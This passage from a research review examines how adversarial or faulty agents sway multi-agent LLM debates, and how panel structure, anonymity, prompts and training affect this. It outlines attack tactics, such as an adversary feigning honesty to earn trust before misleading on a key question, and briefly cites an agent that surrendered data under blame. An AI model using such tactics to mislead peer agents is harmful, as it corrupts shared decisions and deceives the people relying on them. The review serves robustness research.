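For the Llama panel, the bonus on the harmful-revision rate is 89.1 − 35.2 = 53.9 points and the penalty is 90.0 − 89.1 = 0.9 points. The break-even probability is 53.9/54.8, or about 0.98. Taken literally, this means adding the model would be worthwhile even if it were adversarial 97 times in 100.

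The break-even probability is much lower when calculated from final accuracy. The bonus is 71.1 − 41.8 = 29.3 points and the penalty is 41.8 − 21.8 = 20.0, so the break-even probability is 29.3/49.3, or about 0.59. The first figure is so high because the rate used to calculate it was already near its maximum, which left little room for the penalty to show.

| Panel | Break-even on harmful-revision rate | Break-even on final accuracy |
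|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B, hard mathematics | 98% | 59% |
| GPT-4.1, hard mathematics | 88% | 96% |
| Llama 1B, school mathematics | 76% | 34% |

GPT-4.1's accuracy figure is imprecise because its penalty was only 0.3 points. For the smallest models, the adversary lowered accuracy by nearly twice as much as the honest peer raised it.

The formula also gives equal weight to losing a correct answer and gaining one. If a new error counts twice as much as a new correction, the Llama panel's break-even probability on accuracy falls from 59% to 29.3/(29.3 + 40.0), or 42%. That is still far above the chance of compromise that most developers would accept. But the calculation covers only this attack, and a cleverer adversary could reduce accuracy more.

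### Adding an honest model when an adversary is already there

Nilayam and colleagues also started with a panel with one adversarial copy out of three, then replaced one of the two honest copies with an honest gpt-oss-120b. They introduced the flip rate for this test. Among the questions that every honest agent answered correctly at the start, it is the share that at least one of those agents got wrong at the end.

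| Honest agents and questions | No adversary | Adversary from the same model | Same adversary, one honest copy replaced by gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B, hard mathematics | 13.6% | 30.8% | 6.1% |
| GPT-4.1, hard mathematics | 8.7% | 9.1% | 5.4% |
| GPT-4.1, science problems | 0.4% | 7.3% | 2.6% |

The replacement lowered the flip rate in all three settings. The number of honest agents stayed at two, so the drop must come from the change of model and not from an extra ally, which can also help an agent keep a correct answer.

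The researchers count gpt-oss-120b as one of the honest agents, so part of the gain may come from its own steadiness. With two Llama agents, at least one flipped on 30.8% of questions, so the average rate for a single agent was at least half that, or 15.4%. If gpt-oss-120b replaced one of them and never flipped, and the other behaved as before, the rate would still be at least 15.4%. The actual rate was 6.1%, so the remaining Llama agent probably became steadier too.

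The same estimate gives a minimum of about 4.6% for GPT-4.1 on mathematics. The observed rate of 5.4% is above that, so the newcomer's steadiness could explain the whole improvement. On science problems, the observed rate of 2.6% is below the minimum of about 3.7%, though its interval just reaches 3.7%. The estimate is rough because changing a panel member also changes which questions all the honest agents get right at the start. Reporting the remaining original agent's results separately would settle whether the newcomer accounts for the whole improvement.

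On mathematics, the GPT-4.1 panel's agents finished with the same number of correct answers with and without an adversary, but the adversary changed which answers were correct. In 78 cases an agent was right only without the adversary, and in another 78 it was right only with it. Sometimes the adversary led the debate to settle on a wrong answer, and sometimes its presence kept agents from changing a right answer to a wrong one.

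The quality of the adversary's argument made no consistent difference to GPT-4.1. The flip rate was 7.5% when the adversary gave a bare wrong answer, 5.4% when it asserted that answer confidently, 5.8% when it added a brief rationale and 10.0% when it gave an elaborate false derivation. Hao and colleagues had found that specific arguments were more persuasive than bare answers. The mathematical errors here may have been so easy to check that a longer argument added little. Each version also covered only 100 problems.

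### Who passes work to whom

How a panel's members divide the work may matter more than who they are. In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) put one faulty agent into each of six existing systems running on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o. They either rewrote the agent's instructions so that it made subtle mistakes or inserted errors into its messages, usually in a fifth of the lines or sentences. The tasks were coding, mathematics, translation and judging which of two texts was better.

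| Arrangement | How it works | Average loss of performance |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | Agents discuss the task under a superior, such as a judge | 5.5% |
| Flat | Agents exchange messages as equals | 10.5% |
| Linear | Each agent passes its work to the next | 23.7% |

The ranking was the same for both models and both methods of introducing faults. The paper's conclusion gives higher losses for the hierarchical systems (12.1% and 9.2% for the two methods), so the ranking is more dependable than the exact figures.

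Huang and colleagues attribute the result to what the superior agent receives. A debate judge sees another answer to the same problem alongside the faulty one, while the tester in a chain receives only the faulty coder's program. The protection may therefore come from the second attempt at the task, which a flat or linear system could also include.

The six systems differ in the tasks they attempted as well as in their arrangement. One linear and one flat system attempted only coding, where a faulty agent did the most damage (an average loss of 22.6%, compared with 4.7% in translation). This may have made the linear and flat arrangements look worse than they are.

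In the hierarchical systems, the faulty agent was always a subordinate. In two of the other systems, corrupting the agents that assign work lowered performance more than corrupting the agents that do it. In MetaGPT, for example, the coding score was 22.0 with a faulty product manager and 26.8 with a faulty engineer. A hierarchy may therefore protect well against a faulty subordinate but poorly against a fault in the agent that judges the subordinates' work.

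Inserted errors occasionally improved the results, by up to 12.1% for one debate system judging texts. In one coding example, an agent noticed the inserted error and asked for a correction, and its partner fixed both that error and an older one that neither had mentioned. The request to check the work seems to have helped, and a system can include such requests without inserting errors.

### Agents that challenge or inspect

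Huang and colleagues tested two such checks. The Challenger is an added instruction that tells every agent to question the work it receives. The Inspector, inspired by the police agent in *PsySafe*, is an extra agent that intercepts each message and corrects any errors it finds before passing the message on.

The table shows the percentage of coding problems solved by Self-collaboration, a linear system with an analyst, a coder and a tester.

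| Fault | No checks | Challenger | Inspector | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2 | 74.6 | 76.4 | 76.8 |
| Coder's instructions rewritten | 43.3 | 70.7 | 74.4 | 75.0 |
| Errors inserted in coder's messages | 40.9 | 72.0 | 67.7 | 73.8 |

When the fault came from rewritten instructions, it lowered performance by 32.9 points, and the two checks together restored 31.7 of those points, or 96.4%. When it came from inserted errors, they restored 93% of the loss. Either check alone recovered most of the loss.

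The first row shows little sign that these checks caused agents to change correct work, the way teammates' false accusations did in *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*. The Challenger lowered the score by 1.6 points, and the other settings did not lower it.

The Challenger only adds some text to each prompt, though agents may then exchange more messages. The Inspector needs an extra model call for every message, so three agents that each send five messages would need 30 model calls instead of 15. The reported results don't include token use or monetary cost for either role.

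Code is also unusually easy to check, because an agent can trace what a program does, and some systems can run it. Even so, agents in all six systems could accept a faulty line when a comment falsely claimed that its bug had been fixed. An Inspector would also be an attractive target, since anyone who controlled it could alter every message.

### Fewer links between agents

Instead of checking messages, a developer can limit how many each agent reads. Li, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Multi-Agent Debate with Sparse Communication Topology*, measured the density of a panel's connections:

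density = (number of links) ÷ (number of possible links)

A panel of six agents has 15 possible links. If the agents form a ring and each reads only its two neighbours, the panel uses 6 of those links, a density of 2/5. The researchers tested GPT-3.5 agents on 100 questions from each of two mathematics sets.

| Peers each agent reads | Density | MATH accuracy | Input tokens saved | GSM8K accuracy | Input tokens saved |
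|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 64.0% | none | 84.5% | none |
| 4 | 4/5 | 67.5% | 14.6% | 83.5% | 12.7% |
| 3 | 3/5 | 63.0% | 29.2% | 86.5% | 29.1% |
| 2 | 2/5 | 66.0% | 41.5% | 84.5% | 43.6% |

Accuracy shows no steady trend, and most of the differences amount to two or three questions. The drop in input is much clearer. An agent in the ring reads 60% fewer peer messages, but total input falls by less than 60% because each agent still reads the question and instructions.

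Li and colleagues offer two reasons why agents do not need to read every other agent's answer. First, panels in which each agent read only some of the others' answers took longer to agree, which left more rounds in which a correction could spread. Second, each extra answer made an agent less likely to be right on hard questions, where most peers were wrong, although extra answers helped on easy questions. They based the second point on only three questions, but it fits the evidence that agents tend to follow a majority, whether it is right or wrong.

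None of these panels contained an adversary, but simple arithmetic suggests that a ring may slow an attack while making it stronger near the adversary. In a fully connected panel of six, an adversary reaches all five other agents in one round, but each of them also reads four honest peers. In a ring, it reaches only its two neighbours directly and needs three rounds to influence the agent opposite, but its message is half of what those neighbours read, instead of a fifth.

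An agent's position in the network also matters. Li and colleagues linked five Mistral 7B agents and one stronger GPT-3.5 agent in a star, where one agent in the centre exchanges messages with all the others. The task was to predict which reply people had judged less harmful. Accuracy was 67.0% with the stronger model in the centre, 65.8% with it at the edge, and 64.0% without debate. Being in the centre would presumably help an adversary too.

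Later systems choose the links automatically. CortexDebate, for example, connects each agent to the peers it estimates will be useful. *Do We Need Complex Topology Control?* (2026) examines whether such methods have a clear advantage over simple random links, and reports that giving agents distinct random peers makes sparse debate more cost-efficient. Random links may also improve security, because an attacker can't choose its neighbours in advance.

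### Hiding who said what

Agents can also read the same messages without knowing who wrote them. Debate prompts usually label which previous answer is the agent's own and which came from its peers. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, removed those labels and presented the answers in random order. Five copies of a model debated, and each read one peer's answer. The table covers professional medicine questions on which an agent and its peer disagreed.

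| Model | Adopted peer's answer: labelled | Anonymous | Kept own answer: labelled | Anonymous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 80.0% | 51.2% | 19.2% | 48.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.9% | 49.8% | 27.4% | 47.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 61.8% | 50.9% | 38.2% | 47.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.3% | 39.2% | 39.2% | 54.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 40.4% | 40.8% | 48.6% | 47.5% |

Because the agents are copies, a peer's answer is on average no more likely to be right than the agent's own, so an agent that weighed only the content should choose each about equally often. Qwen2.5-32B chose its peer's answer four times as often as its own when the answers were labeled, but the two rates were nearly equal without labels.

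Choi and colleagues describe this with a model in which an agent holds an amount of belief in each answer and adds to it when it reads a response. The amount it adds depends on whose response it is:

P(adopt peer's answer) = (belief in peer's answer + weight of peer) ÷ total

P(keep own answer) = (belief in own answer + weight of self) ÷ total

Suppose an agent has 3 units of belief in its own answer and 2 in its peer's. If it adds a weight of 4 to its peer's answer and 1 to its own, the peer's answer has 6 of the 10 units, and the agent adopts it 60% of the time. If anonymity makes both weights 2.5, that falls to 45%, and the agent favours its own answer, which it believed more strongly.

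The labels pushed agents towards their peers in 18 of 20 combinations of model and question set, and towards themselves in the other two. Batra and colleagues found instead that labelling a response as an agent's own made the agent favour it. The prompts may explain the disagreement. In Choi and colleagues' labelled version, the peer's response comes just before an instruction to consider "these agents' opinions", which seems to mean the peer's. In the anonymous version, the same phrase also covers the agent's own response, so some of the effect may come from the instruction rather than the labels.

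Anonymity reduced harmful answer changes more than helpful ones. For Qwen2.5-32B on the medicine questions, the rate at which agents switched from a right answer to a peer's wrong one fell by 64.3%, while the rate of switching from a wrong answer to a peer's right one fell by 14.9%. Yet the panels' overall accuracy hardly changed. Labels matter mainly when agents disagree, and a majority vote can stay the same even when individual answers change. The change to the prompt takes almost no effort, but it is unlikely to make a panel noticeably more accurate.

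Hiding names could also hide expertise. When Choi and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B agents different roles, anonymity reduced agreement with both a "Doctor" and a general "Assistant" by a third. This did no obvious harm, because both were right about 80% of the time and agents had followed the Assistant more often than the Doctor even when they could see the roles. A panel with a real expert might lose some of the benefit of that expertise. In a panel of different models, writing style may still reveal which model wrote each answer.

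### Weighting peers by past reliability

A system can use expertise without asking agents to judge it. Agents can't check a track record stated in the prompt, but the system can keep its own record of how often each agent has been right. *Dynamic Trust-Aware Sparse Communication Topology for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Consensus* (2026) describes a system that chooses who reads whom during the debate, based on each agent's past reliability and confidence, how far the answers differ, and the state of the task.

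The record can also set the weight of each vote. Suppose three agents choose between two answers independently, and their records show that one is right 90% of the time and the others 60%. A vote from the first should multiply the odds in favour of its answer by 0.9/0.1, or 9. A vote from either of the others should multiply them by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, which makes 2.25 for the two together. The panel should therefore follow the first agent even when both others disagree with it, which makes the panel right 90% of the time, compared with 79.2% under an ordinary majority vote.

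This gain requires a record from questions that are similar to the new ones and have verified answers. It also depends on the agents making independent errors, which copies of one model rarely do.

Weighting agents by their record also makes the panel more vulnerable to an attacker who takes over the reliable agent. If the attacker makes that agent choose the wrong answer every time, the weighted panel is always wrong, whereas an ordinary majority would still be right 36% of the time, when both other agents are right. An adversary could also gain a high weight by answering honestly until an important question arrives. Capping each agent's weight so that two others can outvote it stops any one agent from deciding alone, but in this panel of three it also removes all the benefit of weighting.

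## Instructions and training meant to make agents harder to sway

A developer can't always choose the panel, because an agent may have to deal with other companies' agents or with the public. The developer can still change the agent by adding instructions to its prompt or training the model further. Like the instruction Hao and colleagues tested, either method may keep the agent from changing its mind for good reasons as well as bad ones. It may also fail against kinds of pressure the developer didn't prepare the agent for.

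### BenchForm and peers with a history

*Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (Weng, Chen and Wang, 2025) introduces BenchForm, a test built from 3,299 multiple-choice reasoning questions. A model answers each question alone, then again in four set-ups where six peers answer before it. In two of the set-ups, the prompt also includes earlier questions with the peers' answers.

| Set-up | Peers' earlier answers | Peers' answer now |
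|---|---|---|
| Correct guidance | None | Right |
| Wrong guidance | None | Wrong |
| Trust | Right | Wrong |
| Doubt | Wrong | Right |

The researchers use two main measures:

Conformity rate = (questions right alone but wrong with peers) ÷ (questions right alone)

Independence rate = (questions right alone, under Trust and under Doubt) ÷ (questions right alone)

When the guidance is correct, the conformity rate is instead the share of wrong answers that become right, so a higher rate is better. The table shows the rates for the three set-ups meant to mislead the model.

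| Model | Wrong guidance | Trust | Doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-27B | 39.7% | 28.4% | 66.1% |
| Llama3-70B | 14.7% | 44.4% | 69.9% |
| Qwen2-72B | 28.9% | 30.5% | 30.0% |
| GPT-4o | 24.4% | 37.9% | 26.6% |
| Llama3.1-405B | 10.0% | 15.3% | 43.2% |

BenchForm has no reflection control, so these rates include answers that would have changed anyway. Some of the yielding under Trust may also be sensible, since peers that have just been right five times deserve some weight. However, the model can only find out that they were right by solving the earlier questions itself.

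"Conformity rate" is a misleading name for the Doubt results, because the peers are right in the last round and a model that gives up its own right answer has moved away from them. Weng and colleagues attribute this to distrust, but distrust would not justify the change. If the peers are only guessing, their agreement is not evidence for or against an answer. With four options per question, a group that made one shared guess each time would be wrong five times in a row 24% of the time, so five errors are weak evidence that its answers are worse than guesses.

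Another explanation is that the model continues the run of wrong answers in its prompt. The experiment on majority size partly supports this. The researchers reversed the pattern for some peers, so that under Doubt those peers had been right before and were wrong now. With three of the six peers reversed, Llama3-70B's rate fell from 69.9% to 32.6%. If the model had been relying on peers' records, three reliable peers with a wrong answer should have misled it more often, so breaking the run of wrong answers seems to have mattered more.

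A longer history had a smaller effect than a larger majority. When the number of earlier questions rose from one to five, Llama3-70B's rate under Trust rose from 33.9% to 44.4%, and its independence rate fell from 35.1% to 28.6%. Qwen2-72B's independence rate fell from 61.1% to 57.6%. One dissenter among the six peers made Qwen2-72B more likely to err, raising its rate from about 30% to 39.9%. Soffer and colleagues later found the same effect in some smaller models.

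Weng and colleagues also asked two models to explain why their answers had changed when peers were present. Llama3-70B acknowledged the peers' influence in 160 of 254 cases, and Qwen2-72B in 7 of 260. The two models' conformity rates differ much less than that, so asking an agent whether its peers swayed it is a poor way to find out.

### A bolder persona and a second look

The simplest remedy was to replace the usual system prompt, "You are a helpful assistant", with one describing a thoughtful and independent thinker. This raised Llama3-70B's independence rate from 28.6% to 40.0% and Qwen2-72B's by 11 points to 68.6%. Conformity rates fell in all four set-ups, including correct guidance, so peers who were right corrected fewer of the models' mistakes.

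A second remedy was to ask the model to double-check its answer. Llama3-70B's independence rate rose to 68.5%, and its conformity rate fell from 44.4% to 22.8% under Trust and from 69.9% to 35.2% under Doubt. Part of this gain may come from a second attempt at the question rather than from greater resistance to peers. With Qwen2-72B, the same request raised the conformity rate under Trust from 30.5% to 45.0%, because the model often switched to the majority's answer on reflection. Double-checking also reduced the number of mistakes that correct peers fixed.

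### Quiz games with agreeable and disagreeable peers

In *LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure*, Song, Pala and colleagues (2025) tried both prompts on a new test, KAIROS, and compared them with training. KAIROS imitates a quiz contest, and a program adapts it to each model. The program first records the model's own answer and the probability it assigns to each option. It then writes a history of earlier rounds and gives each peer one of three behaviours for the current question.

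Suppose a model has correctly answered B to the price question and considers A the next most likely option and D the least likely. A supporting peer answers B, a "hard" opponent answers A, and an "easy" opponent answers D. If the model has wrongly answered A, a supporting peer repeats A, a hard opponent gives another plausible wrong answer, and an easy opponent gives the right one.

In KAIROS, the program picks each peer behaviour equally often, so a peer is right about one time in three whether or not the model is right. A model would lose nothing by ignoring peers this unreliable, so KAIROS rewards stubbornness more than a test with competent peers would.

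In the history, how often the peers agreed with the model in earlier rounds ranges from never to always. The 2025 version calls this "trust", although peers who agree with the model can still be wrong. The table shows its effect on Qwen2.5-14B.

| Peers' behaviour now | Measure | Never agreed before | Always agreed before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support a right answer | Right answers kept | 95.4% | 99.2% |
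| Give a plausible wrong answer | Right answers kept | 67.5% | 54.0% |
| Give an implausible wrong answer | Right answers kept | 73.6% | 51.2% |
| Correct a wrong answer | Wrong answers corrected | 67.1% | 72.5% |

A history of agreement made the model a little easier to correct and much easier to mislead. Implausible answers are normally less likely to mislead the model, but a history of agreement removed this protection. An adversarial agent could exploit this by agreeing with its target on earlier questions and then misleading it on the one that matters.

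### How GRPO works

Song and colleagues tried two kinds of training on 10,000 questions from sources that the test did not use. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce a prepared answer, here a short template containing the correct option. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and training makes the successful ones more likely. They used a form called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which repeats four steps:

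1. The model writes several answers to the same prompt.
2. A program gives each answer a reward, such as 1 if it is correct and 0 if not.
3. The program compares each reward with the group's average.
4. Training makes the above-average answers more likely and the below-average ones less likely, with a limit on how far the model can move at once.

The usual formula for the third step is:

advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

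If one of four answers is correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The correct answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong answer gets −0.58. If all four are right or all are wrong, every reward equals the average, so the model learns nothing from that prompt. Comparing answers within a group also removes the need for a second model to predict the expected reward.

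The researchers varied whether the training prompts included peers, whether the model had to argue with itself before answering, and whether it earned extra reward for arguing in contrasting "voices". The simplest version worked best overall. It included peers, let the model reason freely and rewarded only correct answers. Training only on questions the model had first answered wrongly lowered performance with peers by up to 15%.

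### What each kind of training taught

Supervised fine-tuning made models keep 16.3 percentage points fewer of their right answers and correct 6.6 points more of their wrong ones. After this training, Qwen2.5-7B kept 100% of its right answers when peers supported them, up from 81.0%, and a 3-billion-parameter Llama corrected 94.5% of its mistakes when peers gave the right answer, up from 44.1%. But the training often worsened results when peers gave plausible wrong answers. This is what one would expect if the models had learned to copy their peers, perhaps because the short templates didn't include a way to work out which peer was right.

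After GRPO training, models corrected a larger share of their wrong answers, and the share of right answers they kept stayed within one point of the untrained models' level. When peers gave plausible wrong answers, Qwen2.5-14B kept 57.7% of its right answers, up from 54.0% before training. The trained models were better at the questions and no easier to mislead, but the 2025 paper's abstract concludes that the best training made models less robust to social influence.

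The measure of robustness probably explains much of this. It is the relative change in accuracy when peers are present:

robustness = (accuracy with peers − accuracy alone) ÷ (accuracy alone)

Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly when alone, and peers make it abandon 15% of its right answers and correct 15% of its wrong ones. It loses 9 points and gains 6, so its accuracy falls to 57%, a relative change of −5%. Now suppose training raises its accuracy alone to 70% and leaves both 15% rates unchanged. It loses 10.5 points and gains 4.5, so its accuracy falls to 64%, a relative change of −8.6%. The relative change is worse even though the model is as easy to sway as before, because it has more right answers to lose and fewer wrong ones to correct.

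### Why the conclusion changed

*Measuring and Mitigating Rapport Bias of Large Language Models* (Song, Pala and colleagues, 2026), the version published at ICLR, reaches a more favourable conclusion. It reports that carefully configured GRPO improved both robustness and overall performance in smaller models. It also replaces the term "trust" with "rapport", which better describes a history of agreement.

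The training results do not seem to have changed, since the main figures are the same in both versions of the paper. GRPO improved accuracy by 12.3% without peers and 16.4% with them, but these gains are relative to supervised fine-tuning, which did worst. The best GRPO variant scored 65.6% alone and 60.7% with peers. The body of the 2025 paper was less negative than its abstract, describing this variant's robustness as comparable to that of the untrained models.

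The 2025 paper trained only models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. Training with peers in the prompt lowered robustness by about 4% in the 3-billion-parameter models and raised it by about 4% in the larger ones. The published version adds larger models and counts everything up to 32 billion parameters as "smaller", so its favourable conclusion about smaller models may not hold for the smallest.

The effect of the independent persona depended on model size. In models of up to 32 billion parameters, it increased the average loss of accuracy with peers from 5.65% to 11.25%. In larger models, it turned a loss of 3.64% into a gain of 0.12%. A larger model is more often right on its own, so telling it to rely on its own judgement harms its accuracy less. The reflection prompt's effect varied more between models. In the 2025 experiments, it improved Qwen2.5-7B's robustness by 6% and reduced that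 of Llama models by up to 20%.

### Training to resist and to accept

Persuasion-balanced training came before both tests. Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) argued in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* that a model trained only to resist persuasion would stop learning from discussion, while one trained only to accept it would believe anything.

They produced training examples by having two small models discuss trivia questions, with several alternative replies at each turn. The alternatives form a tree, and each reply gets a score:

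score = (1 if the reply's answer is right, otherwise 0) + (sum of the scores of the replies that follow it)

Suppose a peer argues for A on the price question. One reply keeps B and leads to two more replies that give B, so it scores 3. Another reply concedes to A, and no later reply returns to B, so it scores 0. Training then favours the first reply over the second. Examples of resisting were more common than examples of accepting, so the researchers discarded some to balance the two. They trained models with direct preference optimization, which Tan and colleagues also used later.

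The table shows results for Llama-3.1-70B on new trivia discussions. A peer argued for the wrong answer in half of them and for the right answer in the other half.

| Version | Right answers kept | Wrong answers corrected | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 54.5% | 61.5% | 58.0% |
| Trained only to accept | 41.7% | 66.2% | 54.0% |
| Trained only to resist | 50.7% | 13.7% | 32.2% |
| Trained on both | 80.4% | 68.7% | 74.6% |

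Training this model only to resist persuasion did not even help it keep more right answers, because in some runs it learned to refuse to answer. With balanced training, Llama-3.1-8B kept 61.7% of its right answers, up from 27.1%, and corrected about as many wrong ones as before. Mistral-7B kept 53.0%, up from 25.3%, but its correction rate fell from 65.6% to 59.2%. The training runs varied enough that this drop may be due to chance.

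Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also tested pressure that differed from the training discussions. When a user replied "I don't think so. Are you sure?", the original 70B model's accuracy fell from 73.1% to 40.1%, while the balanced model's stayed at about 73%. The user offered no alternative answer or argument, so the training had carried over to a new kind of pressure. In a separate test that used logical arguments for false claims, training reduced the rate at which the model adopted the claims from 60.8% to 22.7%. This test was closer to the training, in which persuaders also used logical arguments, along with emotion and claims of credibility.

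The researchers then paired the 70B model with an untrained 8B model. When neither model was trained, the pair did worse if the stronger one spoke first, because it was then the first to read and react to its partner's answer. On StrategyQA, which requires several steps of reasoning, the untrained pair scored 78.5% when the weaker model spoke first and 73.2% when the stronger one did. After balanced training of the stronger model, these scores were 77.7% and 78.5%. The training removed the penalty for having the stronger model speak first but did not raise the pair's best score.

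The researchers tested which features predicted whether the trained Llama-3.1-8B would change its answer. The probabilities the model gave to its own answer and to its peer's predicted about 96% of cases, while how confident each message sounded made no significant difference. The model had learned to choose whichever answer it found more plausible, which protects it from messages that merely sound confident, but it can still be swayed by a wrong answer that it already finds plausible.

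That limit fits the later results from DuET-PD, where a similar balanced method protected safety answers far better than knowledge answers. Another approach, consistency training, teaches a model to reply the same way whether or not the prompt contains a biasing remark. This makes sense when the remark contains no evidence, but applying it to every peer message would also teach the agent to ignore corrections.

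### Asking for confidence

People who reflect on how sure they are may become harder to persuade, so asking an agent to rate its confidence looks like a simple safeguard. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026) tested this on 1,236 yes-or-no questions about general facts, medical research and hate speech. A persuader argued for the wrong answer over four turns. After each turn, the researchers checked the model's answer in a separate query kept out of the conversation. In one condition, the model also rated its confidence from 0 to 5.

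The ratings lowered average robustness in 12 of the 18 combinations of model and question set. Robustness here is the share of all questions on which the model did not switch from a right answer to a wrong one, so questions it got wrong from the start count as robust. Against the basic appeals, Qwen2.5-7B's robustness on hate speech fell from 61.1% to 4.9%. Mistral 7B's robustness on medical questions rose from 4.7% to 28.1%.

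The researchers also tested an instruction to keep correct answers despite persuasive arguments, and they fine-tuned each model on examples in which persuasion had succeeded. The table shows robustness first without confidence ratings, then with them.

| Model | No remedy | Instruction | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 60.1% / 46.0% | 95.0% / 90.3% | 98.6% / 98.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.1% / 11.4% | 39.2% / 34.4% | 13.7% / 17.3% |
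| Llama 3.2 3B | 9.1% / 15.6% | 24.5% / 14.4% | 11.5% / 30.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 35.7% / 27.2% | 72.1% / 71.1% | 79.3% / 51.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 39.2% / 19.4% | 41.8% / 20.5% | 41.4% / 17.1% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 33.1% / 21.6% | 59.5% / 40.4% | 63.1% / 33.9% |

With neither the instruction nor fine-tuning, giving ratings made every model except Llama 3.2 3B less robust. Ratings also undid much of the benefit of fine-tuning for Mistral and the larger Qwen. When the models gave no ratings, the instruction worked nearly as well as fine-tuning or better in all six, and it took fewer resources. Because the persuader was always wrong, GPT-4o mini's 98.6% after fine-tuning could reflect either better judgment of arguments or a general resistance to changing its answer.

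It is unclear why the ratings do harm. Producing a number may bring out doubts that would otherwise not affect the answer, or the extra task may interfere with the main one. The ratings still gave some warning, since confidence tended to fall over several turns before an answer changed. A developer could get that warning from the model's probabilities in a separate query, without having the agent write a rating in the conversation.

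### Comparing the remedies

The table shows how each remedy did on harmful changes, beneficial changes and kinds of pressure it was not designed or trained for. For the BenchForm prompts, the last column uses results from KAIROS.

| Remedy | Fewer harmful changes? | Beneficial changes kept? | Held against a different kind of pressure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent persona | Yes, in both models | No, right peers corrected fewer mistakes | Only in models above 32 billion parameters |
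| Reflection prompt | Yes for Llama3-70B, mixed for Qwen2-72B | No for Qwen2-72B | Varied by model |
| Instruction to keep correct answers | Yes, but barely for Qwen2.5 7B | Not tested | Not tested |
| Confidence ratings | No, usually more | Not tested | Not tested |
| Fine-tuning on successful persuasion | Yes in three of six models | Not tested | Not tested |
| Supervised fine-tuning in KAIROS | No, more | Yes, they increased | Not tested |
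| GRPO with peers | About the same | Yes, they increased | Not tested |
| Training only to resist | Yes in the two smaller models | No | Yes, but with much lower accuracy |
| Persuasion-balanced training | Yes, in all three models | Yes for both Llama models, slightly fewer for Mistral | Yes, against "Are you sure?" |

Persuasion-balanced training has the best record, but it was tested on models from 2024 and mostly on trivia. The last column lists GRPO as "not tested" because, although the training and test questions came from different sources, the peers behaved the same way in both. A model could therefore have learned how far to trust KAIROS peers in particular. None of these experiments used insults or involved agents with access to email or files. PsySafe's defences don't address these cases either, because they target malicious instructions in an agent's own prompt. A developer worried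 about an agent like Ash, which gave up data when blamed and rushed, would first need to test these remedies against that kind of pressure.
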